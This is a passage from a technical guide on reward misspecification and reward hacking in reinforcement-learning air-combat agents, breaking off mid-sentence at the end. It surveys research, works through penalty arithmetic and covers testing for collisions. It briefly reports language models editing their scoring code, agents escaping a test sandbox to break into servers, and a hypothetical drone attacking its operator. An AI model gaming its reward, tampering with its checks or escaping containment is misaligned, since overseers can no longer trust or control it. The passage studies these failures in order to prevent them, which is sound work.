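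Pan and colleagues used four simulated tasks: controlling cars in traffic, setting social-distancing rules during COVID, playing Riverraid and giving insulin to a patient with diabetes. For each task they wrote a true reward, which represented what the designers wanted, and one or more flawed versions of it. They trained agents only on the flawed versions, then measured how performance on the true reward changed with the size of the agents' neural networks. The number of parameters varied by a factor of between 100 and 10,000, depending on the task.

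| Task | Flaw in the reward used for training | Did the true reward fall? | Was there a sudden change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalises acceleration too lightly | No | No |
| Traffic | Penalises lane changes too lightly | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Counts average speed instead of commuting time | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Measures speed only near a merge | Yes | Yes |
| COVID | Penalises health costs too lightly | No | No |
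| COVID | Ignores political cost | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid | Gives smooth movement too little weight | No | No |
| Riverraid | Adds a penalty for shooting | No | No |
| Insulin | Counts medical risk instead of cost | Yes | No |

The true reward fell in five of the nine cases. In four of those, it dropped suddenly at a certain network size, which Pan and colleagues call a phase transition.

The clearest example involved cars joining a highway from a ramp. The designers wanted short commutes but rewarded high average speed. Agents with small networks let their car merge, which slowed the traffic slightly. Agents with larger networks stopped the car on the ramp, which the smaller agents had shown no sign of doing. Average speed rose because most cars were already on the highway and no longer had to brake, but commuting time also rose because the people on the ramp were stuck.

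Pan and colleagues also varied three measures of capability other than network size. When they let the traffic agent control acceleration more finely, it earned about the same flawed reward but less true reward. Giving the COVID agent better information through more testing also tended to lower the true reward slightly. In Riverraid, longer training at first improved both rewards, but then the true reward declined. The flawed reward in that test gave smooth movement too little weight, and it had caused no harm when only network size changed. A gap that looks harmless in one test can therefore cause harm when the agent improves in another way.

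Checking whether good behaviour earns a high reward would not have revealed most of these flaws. Pan and colleagues calculated the correlation between the flawed and the true reward over 30 runs, for an agent at the start of training and for the trained agent. The correlation was usually lower after training but still clearly positive. They also tried to detect bad agents by comparing their actions with those of an agent that people had approved. Each of the three versions of this detector scored below 60 per cent on at least one task, where guessing would score 50.

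The five failures out of nine are narrower evidence than they seem. Three come from traffic, and the other two depend on a debatable choice of true reward. The larger COVID agent acted early and kept both hospital use and restrictions low. It did worse only because the true reward also penalized restrictions imposed before the public could see many infections. The larger insulin agents reduced medical risk but used more insulin, and the true reward counted only money. Many patients would prefer the larger agents. The highway result, in which a car never leaves the ramp, is much harder to defend.

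Falco's head-on shot may have followed the same pattern, since Darcey says it appeared only once Heron's agents were already very good. But nobody measured separation as the agents improved, so the similarity is unconfirmed.

### When a simplified reward can never mislead

Every reward function simplifies what its designers want. Skalse and colleagues asked when such a simplification is completely safe. They call the written reward and the true reward hackable if switching from one policy to another can raise the written reward while lowering the true one. If no switch can do this, the rewards are unhackable and the simplification is safe.

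Their example is a robot that cleans a house with three rooms, each worth 1 point to the owner. If the written reward counts only the attic and the bedroom, the robot may neglect the kitchen, but a set of rooms that scores higher on the written reward is never worth less to the owner. If the reward counts only the attic, cleaning the attic alone scores 1 and cleaning the other two rooms scores 0, although the owner would prefer the two rooms. Roughly, a reward can safely leave things out if together they matter less than any single thing it still counts.

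That rule fails when outcomes involve chance. Suppose the designers of a dogfighting agent value a win at 1 and keeping a safe distance throughout at 0.2, but the written reward counts only wins. If every agent either always wins or always loses, the written reward is safe, because even a dangerous win is worth more than a careful defeat. But suppose one agent wins 90 per cent of its fights and never keeps its distance, while another wins 80 per cent and always does. The written reward ranks the reckless agent higher, by 0.9 to 0.8, although the careful one is better by the designers' own values, by 1.0 to 0.9. The problem remains even if keeping a safe distance is worth only 0.01, because the written reward would still rank a reckless agent above a careful one that won half a percentage point less often.

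Skalse and colleagues prove a general version of this. They call a written reward unhackable if it never reverses the true reward's order of any two policies. If an agent may use any policy, including those that choose actions at random, a written reward is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does or treats them all as equal. Considering only policies that nearly maximise the written reward doesn't help. For a finite list of policies, there is always an unhackable reward that ranks them differently from the true one and doesn't treat them all as equal. It need not be a simpler version of the true reward, though, and for some lists no useful simplification exists. A team that picks its entry from a fixed number of trained agents, as Heron did, has a finite list, but it would still have to find an unhackable reward, and win rate may not be one.

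The definition is very strict, as Skalse and colleagues acknowledge. A reward counts as hackable if it puts even one pair of policies in the wrong order, however small the difference and even if training would never produce either policy. The proofs also cover only environments with a finite number of states and actions. The theorem therefore doesn't predict that a given combat agent will misbehave, but it does mean that designers can't rule out misbehaviour just by showing that their simplified reward looks sensible. Skalse and colleagues conclude that designers should also limit which policies the agent can use or how hard it optimises.

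### Work since 2022

*Correlated Proxies* (2024), by Laidlaw and colleagues, offers a more practical definition. It starts from a base policy, such as typical human driving, and requires the written reward to correlate with the true one when the agent follows that policy. Reward hacking occurs if optimising the written reward produces a lower true reward than the base policy does. For a dogfight, the base policy could be the way human pilots fly in training. Falco's behaviour would then count as reward hacking if the harm from its near-collisions outweighed the benefit of its extra wins. That depends on the value of the aircraft, which people who watched the AlphaDogfight final disagreed about.

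*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) builds on this definition and proves that, under its assumptions, optimising a reward repaired by its method can't leave the agent worse than the reference policy. This guarantee is weaker than the one Skalse and colleagues looked for, but a designer has some chance of achieving it.

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) studies AI models that learn from human judgements of their output. It splits the learned reward into two parts:

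$$r = \alpha q + (1-\alpha)s$$

Here $q$ is how acceptable the output is, $s$ is an irrelevant feature that people happened to reward, and $\alpha$ is the weight on $q$. If $\alpha$ is 0.7, an output with $q = 0.9$ and $s = 0$ gets a reward of 0.63, while a worse one with $q = 0.6$ and $s = 1$ gets 0.72. The harder a system optimises the reward, the more often it produces the worse output, although most of the weight is on $q$. The paper also constructs a case in which training lowers the share of acceptable outputs even though the reward looked predictive in the training data.

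Much of the recent evidence of reward hacking comes from language models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in 2025 that some recent models edited the code that tested or scored their work, or copied existing solutions. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped the closed environment of a hacking test and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Both examples show that a more capable system can reach things its designers did not think of as part of the task. A dogfighting agent that can only move four flight controls, by contrast, cannot edit its scoring code or break into a server.

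### The story of the drone and its operator

At a London conference in May 2023, Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, described a thought experiment in which a drone killed its own operator, something that had not happened even in simulation.

The story spread because the first account, Robinson and Bridgewater's *Highlights from the RAeS Future Combat Air & Space Capabilities Summit*, presented it as a real test. They wrote it for the Royal Aeronautical Society, which hosted the conference. Gizmodo Australia reproduces the original passage, which describes "one simulated test" in which a drone had to destroy surface-to-air missile sites and a human gave the final go-ahead. Verdict's *Claim that drone chose to kill its operator denied* quotes Hamilton as saying that the operator sometimes told the drone not to attack, "but it got its points by killing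 that threat", so it killed the operator. A radio station's write-up, 98.7 The River's *It looks like the machines are already taking over* (2023), includes a second step in which the drone destroyed the communications tower that carried the operator's orders.

In a correction published on 2 June, which Daily Kos' *AI Drone Operator Frags Its Commanding Officer* reproduces, the Society said that Hamilton "mis-spoke", that the idea came from outside the military and that the Air Force had not tested any armed AI in this way, "real or simulated". Hamilton added that one could see the outcome was plausible without running the experiment. The Air Force said that his remarks "were taken out of context and were meant to be anecdotal", according to Fox News' *Air Force pushes back on claim*.

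The story illustrates a specification gap well, though it is not evidence of what any agent has done. Its reward counts destroyed missile sites whether or not the operator approved the attack. Suppose there are ten sites worth 1 point each, and the operator forbids attacks on three. A drone that obeys scores 7, but one that can stop the operator's orders from getting through scores 10.

A designer might respond by deducting 20 points for killing the operator. The drone would then do best by destroying the tower, which would still earn it 10. If the designer penalises that too, the drone could fly out of radio range or fire before the answer arrives. Each new penalty blocks one way of avoiding the order, but the drone can still gain the 3 extra points by any method the designer has not thought of. Awarding points only for approved targets would remove those extra points, because a drone that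 cut itself off would receive no more approvals. The drone might still gain points by getting approvals it should not have, for instance by reporting a harmless building as a missile site.

The story also leaves out a simpler failure, in which the drone ignores the operator and fires because the reward function gives points for forbidden targets. Killing the operator gains nothing unless the order physically blocks the weapon, and the drone could learn such an attack only in a simulator that lets it destroy the operator or the tower. Ignoring the order requires neither condition, so a real training run with this gap would be much more likely to produce a drone that disobeys than one that attacks its own side.

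## Writing the reward, which outcomes to count and how heavily

In the story of the drone and its operator, each new penalty blocked one trick and left others open. A designer has a better chance of preventing such tricks by listing what could go wrong before training starts. The designer can then work from that list to check that the simulator can produce each outcome, choose how each one enters the training, set the weights, and add up a few reward totals by hand. All of this takes little time and computing compared with a training run.

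### A list of hazards

Rules written for human pilots are a good place to start a list of outcomes to count. The list would include violations of the two rules that the AlphaDogfight finalists broke, on separation and angle of attack. Accident investigators' categories would add others, such as mid-air collision, loss of control, fuel exhaustion and flying a working aircraft into the ground.

Neither source covers every outcome that an agent's reward needs to count. Pilots don't need a rule against ramming an opponent to turn a loss into a draw, because they want to survive. A designer should also account for behaviours that agents have shown in other simulators, such as fleeing, stalling and repeatedly collecting the same reward. The treatments in the table are starting points, and some would change with the task.

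| Hazard | What the simulator must do | Possible treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Collision with another aircraft | Detect contact and destroy both aircraft | Terminal event with a penalty worse than a defeat |
| Passing within 500 feet | Record the smallest separation | Penalty that grows as the gap shrinks |
| Debris from a close kill | Keep running for some seconds after the kill | Penalty for flying through the wreckage |
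| Hitting the ground | Model terrain, or at least a minimum altitude | Terminal event with a penalty |
| Leaving the permitted area | Let the aircraft cross the edge | Penalty, or terminal event with a penalty |
| Overloading the airframe | Calculate the load in each manoeuvre | Hard limit in the flight controls |
| Friendly fire | Let shots hit either side and record who fired | Penalty for the aircraft that fired |
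| Running out of fuel | Track fuel and stop the engine | Terminal event with a penalty |

A penalty suits an outcome that comes in degrees, or one that the designers would accept in exchange for some other benefit. A terminal event suits an outcome that would put a real aircraft out of the fight. It usually needs a penalty as well, because ending the episode does not in itself penalize the agent. A hard limit suits an action the aircraft should never take. The designer builds the limit into the controls so that the policy cannot command that action.

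*Homotopy Based Reinforcement Learning with Maximum Entropy for Autonomous Air Combat* combines a hard limit, rules for losing the fight, and a penalty. Its simulator keeps the wing's angle to the airflow within 15 degrees whatever the policy commands. An aircraft loses the fight if it pulls more than 10 g or leaves the band between 2,000 and 8,000 metres, and each step without a result brings a small penalty. A hard limit is safe only if the real aircraft has it too, because the agent gets no practice staying within the limit on its own.

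Checking the simulator includes finding out how often it applies its collision rule, since most simulators check aircraft positions only once per step. Suppose two F-16s are closing head-on at 1,500 feet per second, and the rule counts a collision when their centres are within 50 feet, roughly the length of one aircraft. At ten checks a second, they come 150 feet nearer between checks and can fly straight through each other undetected. At fifty checks a second, they come 30 feet nearer each time, and the rule will catch a direct hit.

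The same problem can arise in a slow simulator. In the printed equations of *Reinforcement Learning Based Self-play and State Stacking Techniques for Noisy Air Combat*, each aircraft moves up to 8 metres per step, and a crash means a separation under 10 metres. Suppose two aircraft pass in opposite directions at top speed, 9 metres apart at their closest. They move 16 metres relative to each other in each step, but they are within crash range for less than 9 metres of relative travel. The simulator would miss nearly half of these crashes.

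### What six published rewards count

The table compares six published rewards on five of the hazards. "No term" means only that the reward has no term for the outcome, and some of the simulators could not have produced that outcome anyway.

| Reward | Collision between aircraft | Ground or low altitude | Leaving the area | Friendly fire | Kill by ramming |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Enhancing Aerial Combat Tactics through Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* | No term; the simulator ignores contact | No term; constant altitude | −5 | −2 | Cannot happen |
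| Li and colleagues | No term | −4 per step when too low or too high | No term | One against one | Possible, but earns no success reward |
| *Reinforcement Learning Based Self-play and State Stacking Techniques for Noisy Air Combat* | −1 | No term; flat world | No term; closed box | One against one | −1, as for any crash |
| *Homotopy Based Reinforcement Learning with Maximum Entropy for Autonomous Air Combat* | No term | Counts as a loss | No term for the sides, only for altitude | One against one | No term |
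| *Evolutionary Enhanced Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Air Combat* | No term | No term | No term | No term | No separate term |
| *Intent-Context Synergy Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous UAV Decision-Making in Air Combat* | No term of its own | No term; constant altitude | Penalty | One friendly drone | No weapons or kills |

The second row refers to *An Imitative Reinforcement Learning Framework for Autonomous Dogfight* (Li, Zuo and colleagues, 2024), a version of the pursuit-lock-launch paper described earlier. A row for Lockheed Martin's shooters would contain only a penalty for flying too low.

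Only one of the six reward functions has a term for a collision. Three of the simulators keep every aircraft at one altitude, so a penalty for hitting the ground would never apply in them. The omission becomes a problem when someone reuses the reward in a simulator where altitude varies. The hierarchical agent's designers (first row) say that they are building a three-dimensional version with realistic flight physics. Their agents will be able to hit the ground in that version, and the published reward has no term for it.

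*Homotopy Based Reinforcement Learning* sets the lower end of its attack range at 200 metres, which it calls the minimum collision range. An aircraft that comes closer can't win from there, but the simulator records it as surviving, and it receives only the ordinary penalty for one more step. The rule removes a reason to press an attack below 200 metres but gives the agent no reason to avoid flying that close.

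A reward can also discourage an outcome without a separate term for it. In *Intent-Context Synergy Reinforcement Learning*, a drone has to reach a target without being caught, and it loses points whenever it is within an enemy's 1.5-kilometre detection range. A collision happens well within that range, so the penalty discourages collisions with enemies too. But three policies take turns flying the drone, and the one for cruising trains on a reward that leaves out this penalty. While that policy is in control, the protection depends on the switching between policies rather than on the reward.

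The hierarchical agent has a similar weakness in its higher-level policy, the commander, which decides whether each aircraft should follow the fight policy or the escape policy and which opponent to attack. The designers left the friendly-fire penalty out of the commander's reward. The commander can't fire a weapon itself, but it can keep sending aircraft into crowded fights where such accidents happen without lowering its own score. The boundary penalty is also weaker for the commander. It gains 1 for a kill and loses 2 when an aircraft leaves the area, so two kills followed by an exit add up to zero, although the designers had set the lower policies' penalty so that this sequence would end below zero. Anyone who approves a system of several policies has to go through the hazard list separately for each policy.

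The same paper is the only one of the six whose kill reward depends on direction, with a kill from behind the opponent earning more than one from the front. Even so, most of the defeats that remained in one of its tests happened when two aircraft met head-on and fired at the same time, each with about the same chance. The bonus made the safer attack more attractive, but head-on kills still earned a reward.

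### How heavy a collision penalty should be

Once an outcome is in the reward, its weight sets an exchange rate. The figures in this illustration are invented. Suppose a head-on attack wins 80 per cent of fights and ends in a collision 5 per cent of the time, while an attack from behind wins 70 per cent and collides 0.1 per cent of the time. A win is worth 1, a collision costs $C$, and anything else counts as 0. The two attacks then score

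$$0.80 - 0.05\,C \quad\text{and}\quad 0.70 - 0.001\,C.$$

With a penalty of 1, the head-on attack scores 0.75 and the attack from behind scores 0.699, so an agent that learns well will attack head-on. The attack from behind scores higher only when the penalty $C$ exceeds $0.10/0.049$, or about 2.04. In general, the safer attack scores higher only when the penalty exceeds the difference in win rate divided by the difference in collision rate.

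A rarer accident needs a heavier penalty. If the head-on attack collided only 1 per cent of the time, the threshold would rise to about 11. The threshold can also rise as the agent improves. If training raised the head-on attack's win rate to 90 per cent at the original collision rate, the penalty would have to exceed 4.08. A weight that worked in an early test may therefore fail later in training.

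The penalty can also be too high. Above 700 in this example, even the attack from behind scores less than zero, so the agent does best by refusing to fight. A very heavy penalty can cause the same problem earlier in training, when an unskilled agent still collides often and may learn to avoid opponents before it learns to shoot. The range between 2.04 and 700 is wide, and designers can't choose a weight within it by arithmetic alone. A penalty of 3 means that they would accept one collision in exchange for three wins, which someone might defend for a cheap drone but hardly anyone would for an aircraft with a pilot on board.

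Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2023) turned this reasoning into a test in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*. They offer eight quick checks for a reward function and apply them to published rewards for self-driving cars. One check compares the total reward for three outcomes: a successful drive, a crash, and a car that stays parked. They use these totals to calculate how often the car could crash before staying parked would score higher. Under the published rewards, driving would still score higher at crash rates far above those of even drunk teenage drivers. The designers surely didn't intend this, but they had picked numbers that trained well without checking what crash rates those numbers implied.

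The same check works for a dogfight, with declining to fight in place of staying parked. If a win scores 1, a collision −1 and every other outcome 0, an agent that wins 50 of 100 fights and collides in 49 scores higher than one that never fights. If the designer would not be willing to fly that agent, the collision penalty is too small relative to the reward for winning.

The only published crash penalty in the table, −1, should instead be compared with the reward for a whole episode, because that agent earns up to 1 point per step for following its opponent. The best agents in *Reinforcement Learning Based Self-play and State Stacking Techniques for Noisy Air Combat* scored about 107 per episode, so one step at −1 takes away less than 1 per cent of the total. If the crash also ended the episode, the agent would lose everything it could still have earned by following, which could be most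 of the 107 points if it crashed early. A reviewer therefore needs to know whether a crash ends the episode before judging the size of the penalty.

### Collisions that save the agent points

A collision can raise an agent's score even when no term in the reward function rewards it. Suppose a win is worth 1, a draw 0 and a defeat −1, and the simulator records a collision as a draw because both aircraft are lost. An agent with a 90 per cent chance of losing and a 10 per cent chance of winning has an expected score of −0.8. Ramming its opponent raises that to 0. The worse the agent's position, the more it gains by ramming, so this behaviour would show up in losing fights and might never appear in tests against weak opponents.

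*Evolutionary Enhanced Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* multiplies its 1,000-point penalty for defeat by 0.3 and gives 0 for any result other than victory or defeat. If a simulator recorded mutual destruction as neither, an agent facing certain defeat would score 300 points more by causing mutual destruction. The paper's reward for a good position is at most 0.4 per step, so earning as much would take 750 steps of perfect positioning.

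Counting a collision as a defeat for both sides removes most, but not all, of this incentive. An agent that is certain to lose is then indifferent between losing and ramming, so any small extra penalty for staying in the fight will make it prefer ramming. A collision should therefore score worse than a defeat. In team fights, if ramming removes one aircraft from each side and the last side flying wins, the larger team can win by ramming repeatedly. A reward for the team's result will favour this unless the reward function also penalises each lost aircraft.

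Running penalties create the other common incentive to crash, because they can make an early death cheaper than a long fight, as described earlier. In a third illustration, an agent that cannot improve its position loses 0.5 per step. With a discount factor of 0.99, the total it faces is

$$\frac{0.5}{1-0.99} = 50.$$

An agent penalized 0.5 per step gains by colliding if the collision ends the episode and carries a penalty of less than 50. When only 100 steps remain, that threshold falls to about 32, still far more than many published crash penalties. A higher discount factor raises the threshold. At the 0.996 used in *Homotopy Based Reinforcement Learning*, the threshold of 50 would become 125.

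That paper also reports results that fit this pattern, although it explains them differently. One agent's reward combined the outcome of the fight with a small penalty per step. A second agent's reward added a term for good angles and distance. This term was never positive, so in practice it was a further penalty on every step, smaller in good positions and larger in bad ones. Both agents then attacked an aircraft that flew straight and level. From a disadvantageous start, the first agent won 6.6 per cent of 10,000 fights, which lasted about 45 seconds on average. The second won none, and its fights lasted 26 seconds on average. Fights that end that early without a win are mostly defeats. When each agent fought a copy of itself, 43,785 of 100,000 fights ended in a draw for the first agent and 1 for the second.

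The designers conclude that the extra reward misdirected the agent's learning. The short fights suggest that it may also have given the agent a better score for losing quickly than for a long struggle. The designers don't report how the second agent lost. If it pulled too many g or left the permitted altitudes on purpose, that would be strong evidence for the second explanation. If it flew into the opponent's sights by mistake, the evidence would be weaker.

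Li and colleagues report that during training, the agent in their simulated dogfight mastered two ways of bringing down its opponent, by missile and by ramming. Only a missile hit earned the 800-point success reward. This made ramming score lower in total than missiles, as the designers had intended, but did not stop the agent from learning to ram.

The penalties at each step may explain why. The agent loses points for its distance from the opponent and for the angle between its course and the opponent. Against an opponent that flew straight, the best version hit every time but averaged only 72 points, so penalties, including 6 points for the launch, took away nearly 730 of the 800 points. Two other training methods never hit that opponent and averaged −791 and −1,033. For an agent that can't get its missile to hit, bringing the opponent down by any means stops the losses. Li and colleagues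 don't give the average score for ramming, so this remains a guess, but a penalty for the agent's own destruction would be easy to add.

The designer can fix this in either of two simple ways. One is to make the collision penalty larger than the largest total time penalty the agent could avoid by colliding, which is 50 here. The other is to remove the time penalty, since the discount factor already encourages a quick win by making a later one count for less.

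### Penalties that arrive late

Discounting encourages quick wins, but it works against safety when the danger is further off because it reduces the weight of later penalties. The reduction depends on the number of steps between the decision and the penalty, and two simulators with the same discount factor can take very different numbers of steps per second.

| Steps per second | Discount factor | Share left after 1 second | After 3 seconds | After 10 seconds |
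|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.99 | 61% | 22% | 0.7% |
| 10 | 0.99 | 90% | 74% | 37% |
| 10 | 0.95 | 60% | 21% | 0.6% |
| 50 | 0.998 | 90% | 74% | 37% |

The first row matches Lockheed Martin's agent. The third matches the hierarchical agent if each of its training steps lasts a tenth of a second, the typical length its designers give.

Discounting hardly changes the balance between a reward and a penalty that arrive together, because it shrinks both. In a head-on pass, the kill comes a fraction of a second before the collision, so the earlier calculation of 2.04 needs only a small correction. The danger is greater when the agent collects small rewards on the way to a distant penalty. Suppose it earns 0.005 per step for pointing at an opponent during a three-second approach, at fifty steps a second, and then receives a penalty of 1 for colliding. Without discounting, the rewards add up to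 0.75, which is less than the penalty, so the agent does better to avoid the approach. With a discount factor of 0.99, the rewards are worth 0.39 and the penalty 0.22, so the agent does better to make the approach even though it ends in a collision.

*Enhancing Aerial Combat Tactics* sets a 5-point penalty for leaving the area, which discounting can make too weak to deter the agent. Without discounting, two kills followed by an exit always give a negative total, because a kill is worth at most 2 points by the designers' account. But the agent maximises the discounted sum, with a factor of 0.95. If it leaves three seconds after the kills, the penalty counts as about 1.1 points and the total is positive. Depending on the value of the kills, the shortest delay that makes the total positive is between half a second and two seconds. An agent chasing opponents towards the edge would therefore gain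 by following them, taking the kills and flying out.

Turning away takes longer still. The more agile of the two aircraft types turns at up to 5 degrees per second, so if it is heading straight for the edge, it has to begin its turn about 11.5 seconds before it would cross, whatever its speed. That is 115 steps, and 5 points that far ahead count as 0.014. With a discount factor of 0.99, they would count as 1.6.

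This may partly explain why the designers saw some agents flee and leave the area in replays, even while following the fight policy and even when their side had far more aircraft. The designers treat this as a failure and suggest that the agents had too little practice in lopsided fights. Both explanations could be right, and retraining with a higher discount factor would be an easy way to test whether the discount factor contributes.

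A designer who increases a simulator's steps per second should also raise the discount factor. Going from 10 steps a second to 50 means replacing 0.99 with its fifth root, about 0.998, as in the last row of the table. Higher factors usually make learning slower and less stable, because the agent has to trace each result back through more decisions. Alternatively, the designer can penalize the agent earlier, for being on a course that will bring it within 500 feet of another aircraft in the next three seconds, while it can still turn away. This warning penalty needs the same checks as any other term, since the agent could lose points for a pass that would have been safe.

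### What safe shaping does not cover

The potential-based shaping of Ng, Harada and Russell, described earlier, is safe only if the potential $\Phi$ is zero when the episode ends. Over an episode of $T$ steps, the discounted payments add up to

$$\gamma^{T}\,\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0).$$

The final potential depends on how the fight ended, which designers can easily forget. Suppose the potential is minus the distance to the opponent in thousands of feet, so that it rises as the agent closes in. A fight that ends in a collision finishes at 0, while one that reaches the time limit with the aircraft 10,000 feet apart finishes at −10. Unless the designer sets the potential to zero at every terminal event, the shaping itself gives an agent that rams a higher total than one that keeps its distance.

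Leaving out the discount factor also breaks the guarantee, though the damage can be small. *Intent-Context Synergy Reinforcement Learning* describes its navigation reward as potential-based, but its formula pays for the plain change in distance at each step:

$$-\lambda\,(d_t - d_{t-1})$$

Here $d_t$ is the distance to the target and $\lambda$ is a weight. With a discount factor of 0.99, a drone that moves forward and then back the same distance on the next step loses slightly less than it gained, because the loss comes later. Repeating this forever would give it a total of about half the reward from the first move forward. If the reward counted moves closer but didn't penalize moves away, the total would be about fifty times that first reward. The missing factor therefore gives the drone much less to gain from going back and forth than the one-sided reward does, and little reason to do it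 when a large reward is waiting at its destination.

Shaping that rewards good positions directly, rather than changes in position, has no such protection. In *Homotopy Based Reinforcement Learning*, the agent with an extra reward for angles and distance won 7.4 per cent of fights that began head-on, while the agent without it won 73.3 per cent. From an advantageous start, both agents won every fight, but the one with the extra reward won faster. The paper's remedy is to train with the extra reward first and then withdraw it in up to a hundred small stages. An agent trained this way won 99.9 per cent of the head-on fights and 98.4 per cent of those from a disadvantageous start, where the other two almost always failed.

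Withdrawing the extra reward leaves the agent training on the original reward, so any gap in the original remains, as it does with potential-based shaping. Here, the original reward has no term for coming within 200 metres. Neither method guarantees that training will find the best policy, so shaping still affects which imperfect policy a training run ends with.

### Weights chosen by trial and error

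Few designers work through all this arithmetic. *Evolutionary Enhanced Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* reports that its three weights were chosen empirically and kept fixed in every experiment, which is common practice. Designers try a reward, watch how the agent behaves, change a number and train again.

Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) studied this habit in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*. Their computer experiments showed that designers can overfit a reward to one learning algorithm and its settings, so that it works worse with others. They then watched experts design rewards and found signs of the same overfitting. The experts also tended to judge how good each action was in a given situation, whereas the algorithm maximises the total reward over the whole episode. Someone who thinks in single steps may well consider −1 a severe penalty for a crash without noticing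 that the agent can recover that loss in two steps.

Adding up the rewards for whole episodes by hand corrects for this and takes only a few minutes. For the fight policy in *Enhancing Aerial Combat Tactics*, without discounting, an agent that destroys two opponents and survives scores between 2 and 4, one that avoids the fight altogether scores 0, and one that destroys an opponent and is then shot down scores between −1 and 0. The reward therefore ranks avoiding the fight above an even trade. The designers may have wanted that, but a commander who needed an area defended would not.

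Reading the formulas closely helps too. The same paper says that its kill reward encourages economical use of ammunition, but the printed formula adds the share of ammunition the agent has already used, so an agent that has fired more earns more for a kill. This may be a misprint, which a reviewer can check in the designers' published code.

When designers choose between two rewards by trial and error, the choice also depends on which result they look at. The hierarchical agent's designers tested a stricter rule for friendly fire, which took 2 points from the aircraft that was hit as well as from the one that fired. Friendly fire fell, but so did the number of kills, and draws became more common. The designers kept the original rule and concluded that accepting some risk of friendly fire can improve combat performance.

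Accepting more friendly fire for a higher win rate is defensible for simulated aircraft, and the researchers did so openly, counting friendly kills separately from other losses. It would be a strange choice for aircraft with pilots in them. A team that compared the two rewards only by win rate would have made the same choice without learning that it increased friendly fire. Automating the search doesn't remove this problem. *Evolutionary Enhanced Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* makes slightly altered copies of its agent and keeps the best, but it ranks them by the same reward that trained them, so a copy that exploits a gap in the reward looks like an improvement.

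Constrained reinforcement learning caps the collision rate directly, so designers don't have to decide how heavily to weigh a collision against a win. They still have to choose which outcomes to measure, and any hazard they omit will have no weight or cap.

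## Testing a trained agent for behaviour the reward did not cover

A designer can work through a list of hazards and still miss one, so someone has to examine what the trained agent does. The usual measures of a combat agent are its win rate, its total reward and its Elo rating, a score borrowed from chess that depends only on who won, lost or drew against whom. These measures reflect dangerous flying only if the reward or the rules of the fight count it.

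Pope and colleagues at Lockheed Martin flew each version of their agent in 300 test fights and chose their entry for the AlphaDogfight final solely by wins minus losses. The version they entered had the highest score, 134. Their results table separates gun kills from losses at the hard deck but omits how close the aircraft came to each other. An agent that passed within 50 feet of its opponent in every fight would have scored the same as one that never came within 600 feet, if their win and loss totals were the same.

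### Measuring what the reward leaves out

The tester saves the position, velocity, attitude and control inputs of every aircraft at every step of every test fight. This record lets the tester check for a new hazard later without flying the fights again.

| Quantity | How to calculate it | What it can expose |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum separation | Smallest distance between any two aircraft during the fight | Near-collisions and ramming |
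| Closure rate | Speed at which the distance shrinks; distance divided by this speed gives the time to impact | Passes that leave no time to turn away |
| Altitude margin | Height above the hard deck; dividing it by the rate of descent gives the seconds left | Dives that end just above the limit |
| Fire near friendly aircraft | Time spent firing with a friendly aircraft in range and within a few degrees of the nose | Shots that could have hit the agent's own side but didn't |
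| Time and cause of the ending | Read from the terminal event | Stalling, fleeing and early crashes |

Flight-training rules set limits for some of these quantities. The tester writes each rule as a condition on the record, checks every fight against it and counts the violations. The example below uses an invented fight and the two rules that the AlphaDogfight finalists broke: aircraft must stay at least 500 feet apart, and a gun attack must not come from more than 135 degrees off the opponent's tail. The aircraft close head-on at 1,500 feet per second, and the simulator saves ten entries a second. The agent fires until the range is 800 feet and then makes a level 9 g turn, while its opponent flies straight on.

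| Time | Distance | Angle from the opponent's tail | Firing? | Rule broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 s | 3,060 feet | 180° | No | None |
| 0.1 s | 2,910 feet | 180° | Yes | Angle |
| 1.5 s | 810 feet | 180° | Yes | Angle |
| 1.6 s | 660 feet | 180° | No | None |
| 1.8 s | 360 feet | 178° | No | Separation |
| 2.0 s | 70 feet | 150° | No | Separation |
| 2.1 s | 103 feet | 30° | No | Separation |
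| 2.4 s | 552 feet | 12° | No | None |

In the full record, 15 entries in a row break the rule on angle and 6 in a row break the rule on separation. The tester should count each unbroken run as one violation, because otherwise the total would depend on how often the simulator saves an entry. This pass therefore has two violations. Under the contest's damage formula, the agent is credited with 0.65 of damage dealt for the same pass and loses nothing.

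The smallest distance in the record is 70 feet, but the aircraft came closer than that between two entries. Let $\mathbf{r}$ be the opponent's position relative to the agent at one entry, and $\boldsymbol{\Delta}$ the change in that position by the next. If both aircraft fly nearly straight in between, the closest point comes after a fraction $s$ of the interval, and the smallest distance is $d_{\min}$:

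$$s = -\frac{\mathbf{r}\cdot\boldsymbol{\Delta}}{|\boldsymbol{\Delta}|^{2}}, \qquad d_{\min} = |\mathbf{r} + s\,\boldsymbol{\Delta}|.$$

If $s$ falls below 0 or above 1, the nearer of the two entries is the closest point. For the entries at 2.0 and 2.1 seconds, $s$ is 0.37 and the true miss distance is 41 feet.

A kill can hide a violation of the minimum-separation rule. If a head-on attack destroys the opponent at 500 feet, the episode stops there and the smallest recorded separation is 500 feet, which satisfies the rule. The tester has to keep the simulator running for a few seconds after the kill, or calculate how both flight paths would have continued.

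The choice of rule also affects the count. Civil aviation uses the near mid-air collision, which *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer, 2020) defines as two aircraft passing within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. An agent that flies 300 feet directly above its opponent breaks the separation bubble but does not meet this definition. A tester who used the civil rule would miss many passes that a fighter instructor would stop.

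Averages can also hide dangerous flying, because a few long chases at 3,000 feet can offset several passes at 40 feet. The share of fights with at least one violation and a list of the closest passes are more useful. Splitting the violation counts by wins, draws and losses also helps, since an agent that benefits from ramming would ram mostly in fights it was about to lose.

### How many fights a claim needs

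Suppose an agent collides in a fraction $p$ of its fights. If the fights are independent, the chance of seeing no collision in $n$ of them is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5 per cent gives the highest collision rate that a clean test leaves plausible at 95 per cent confidence:

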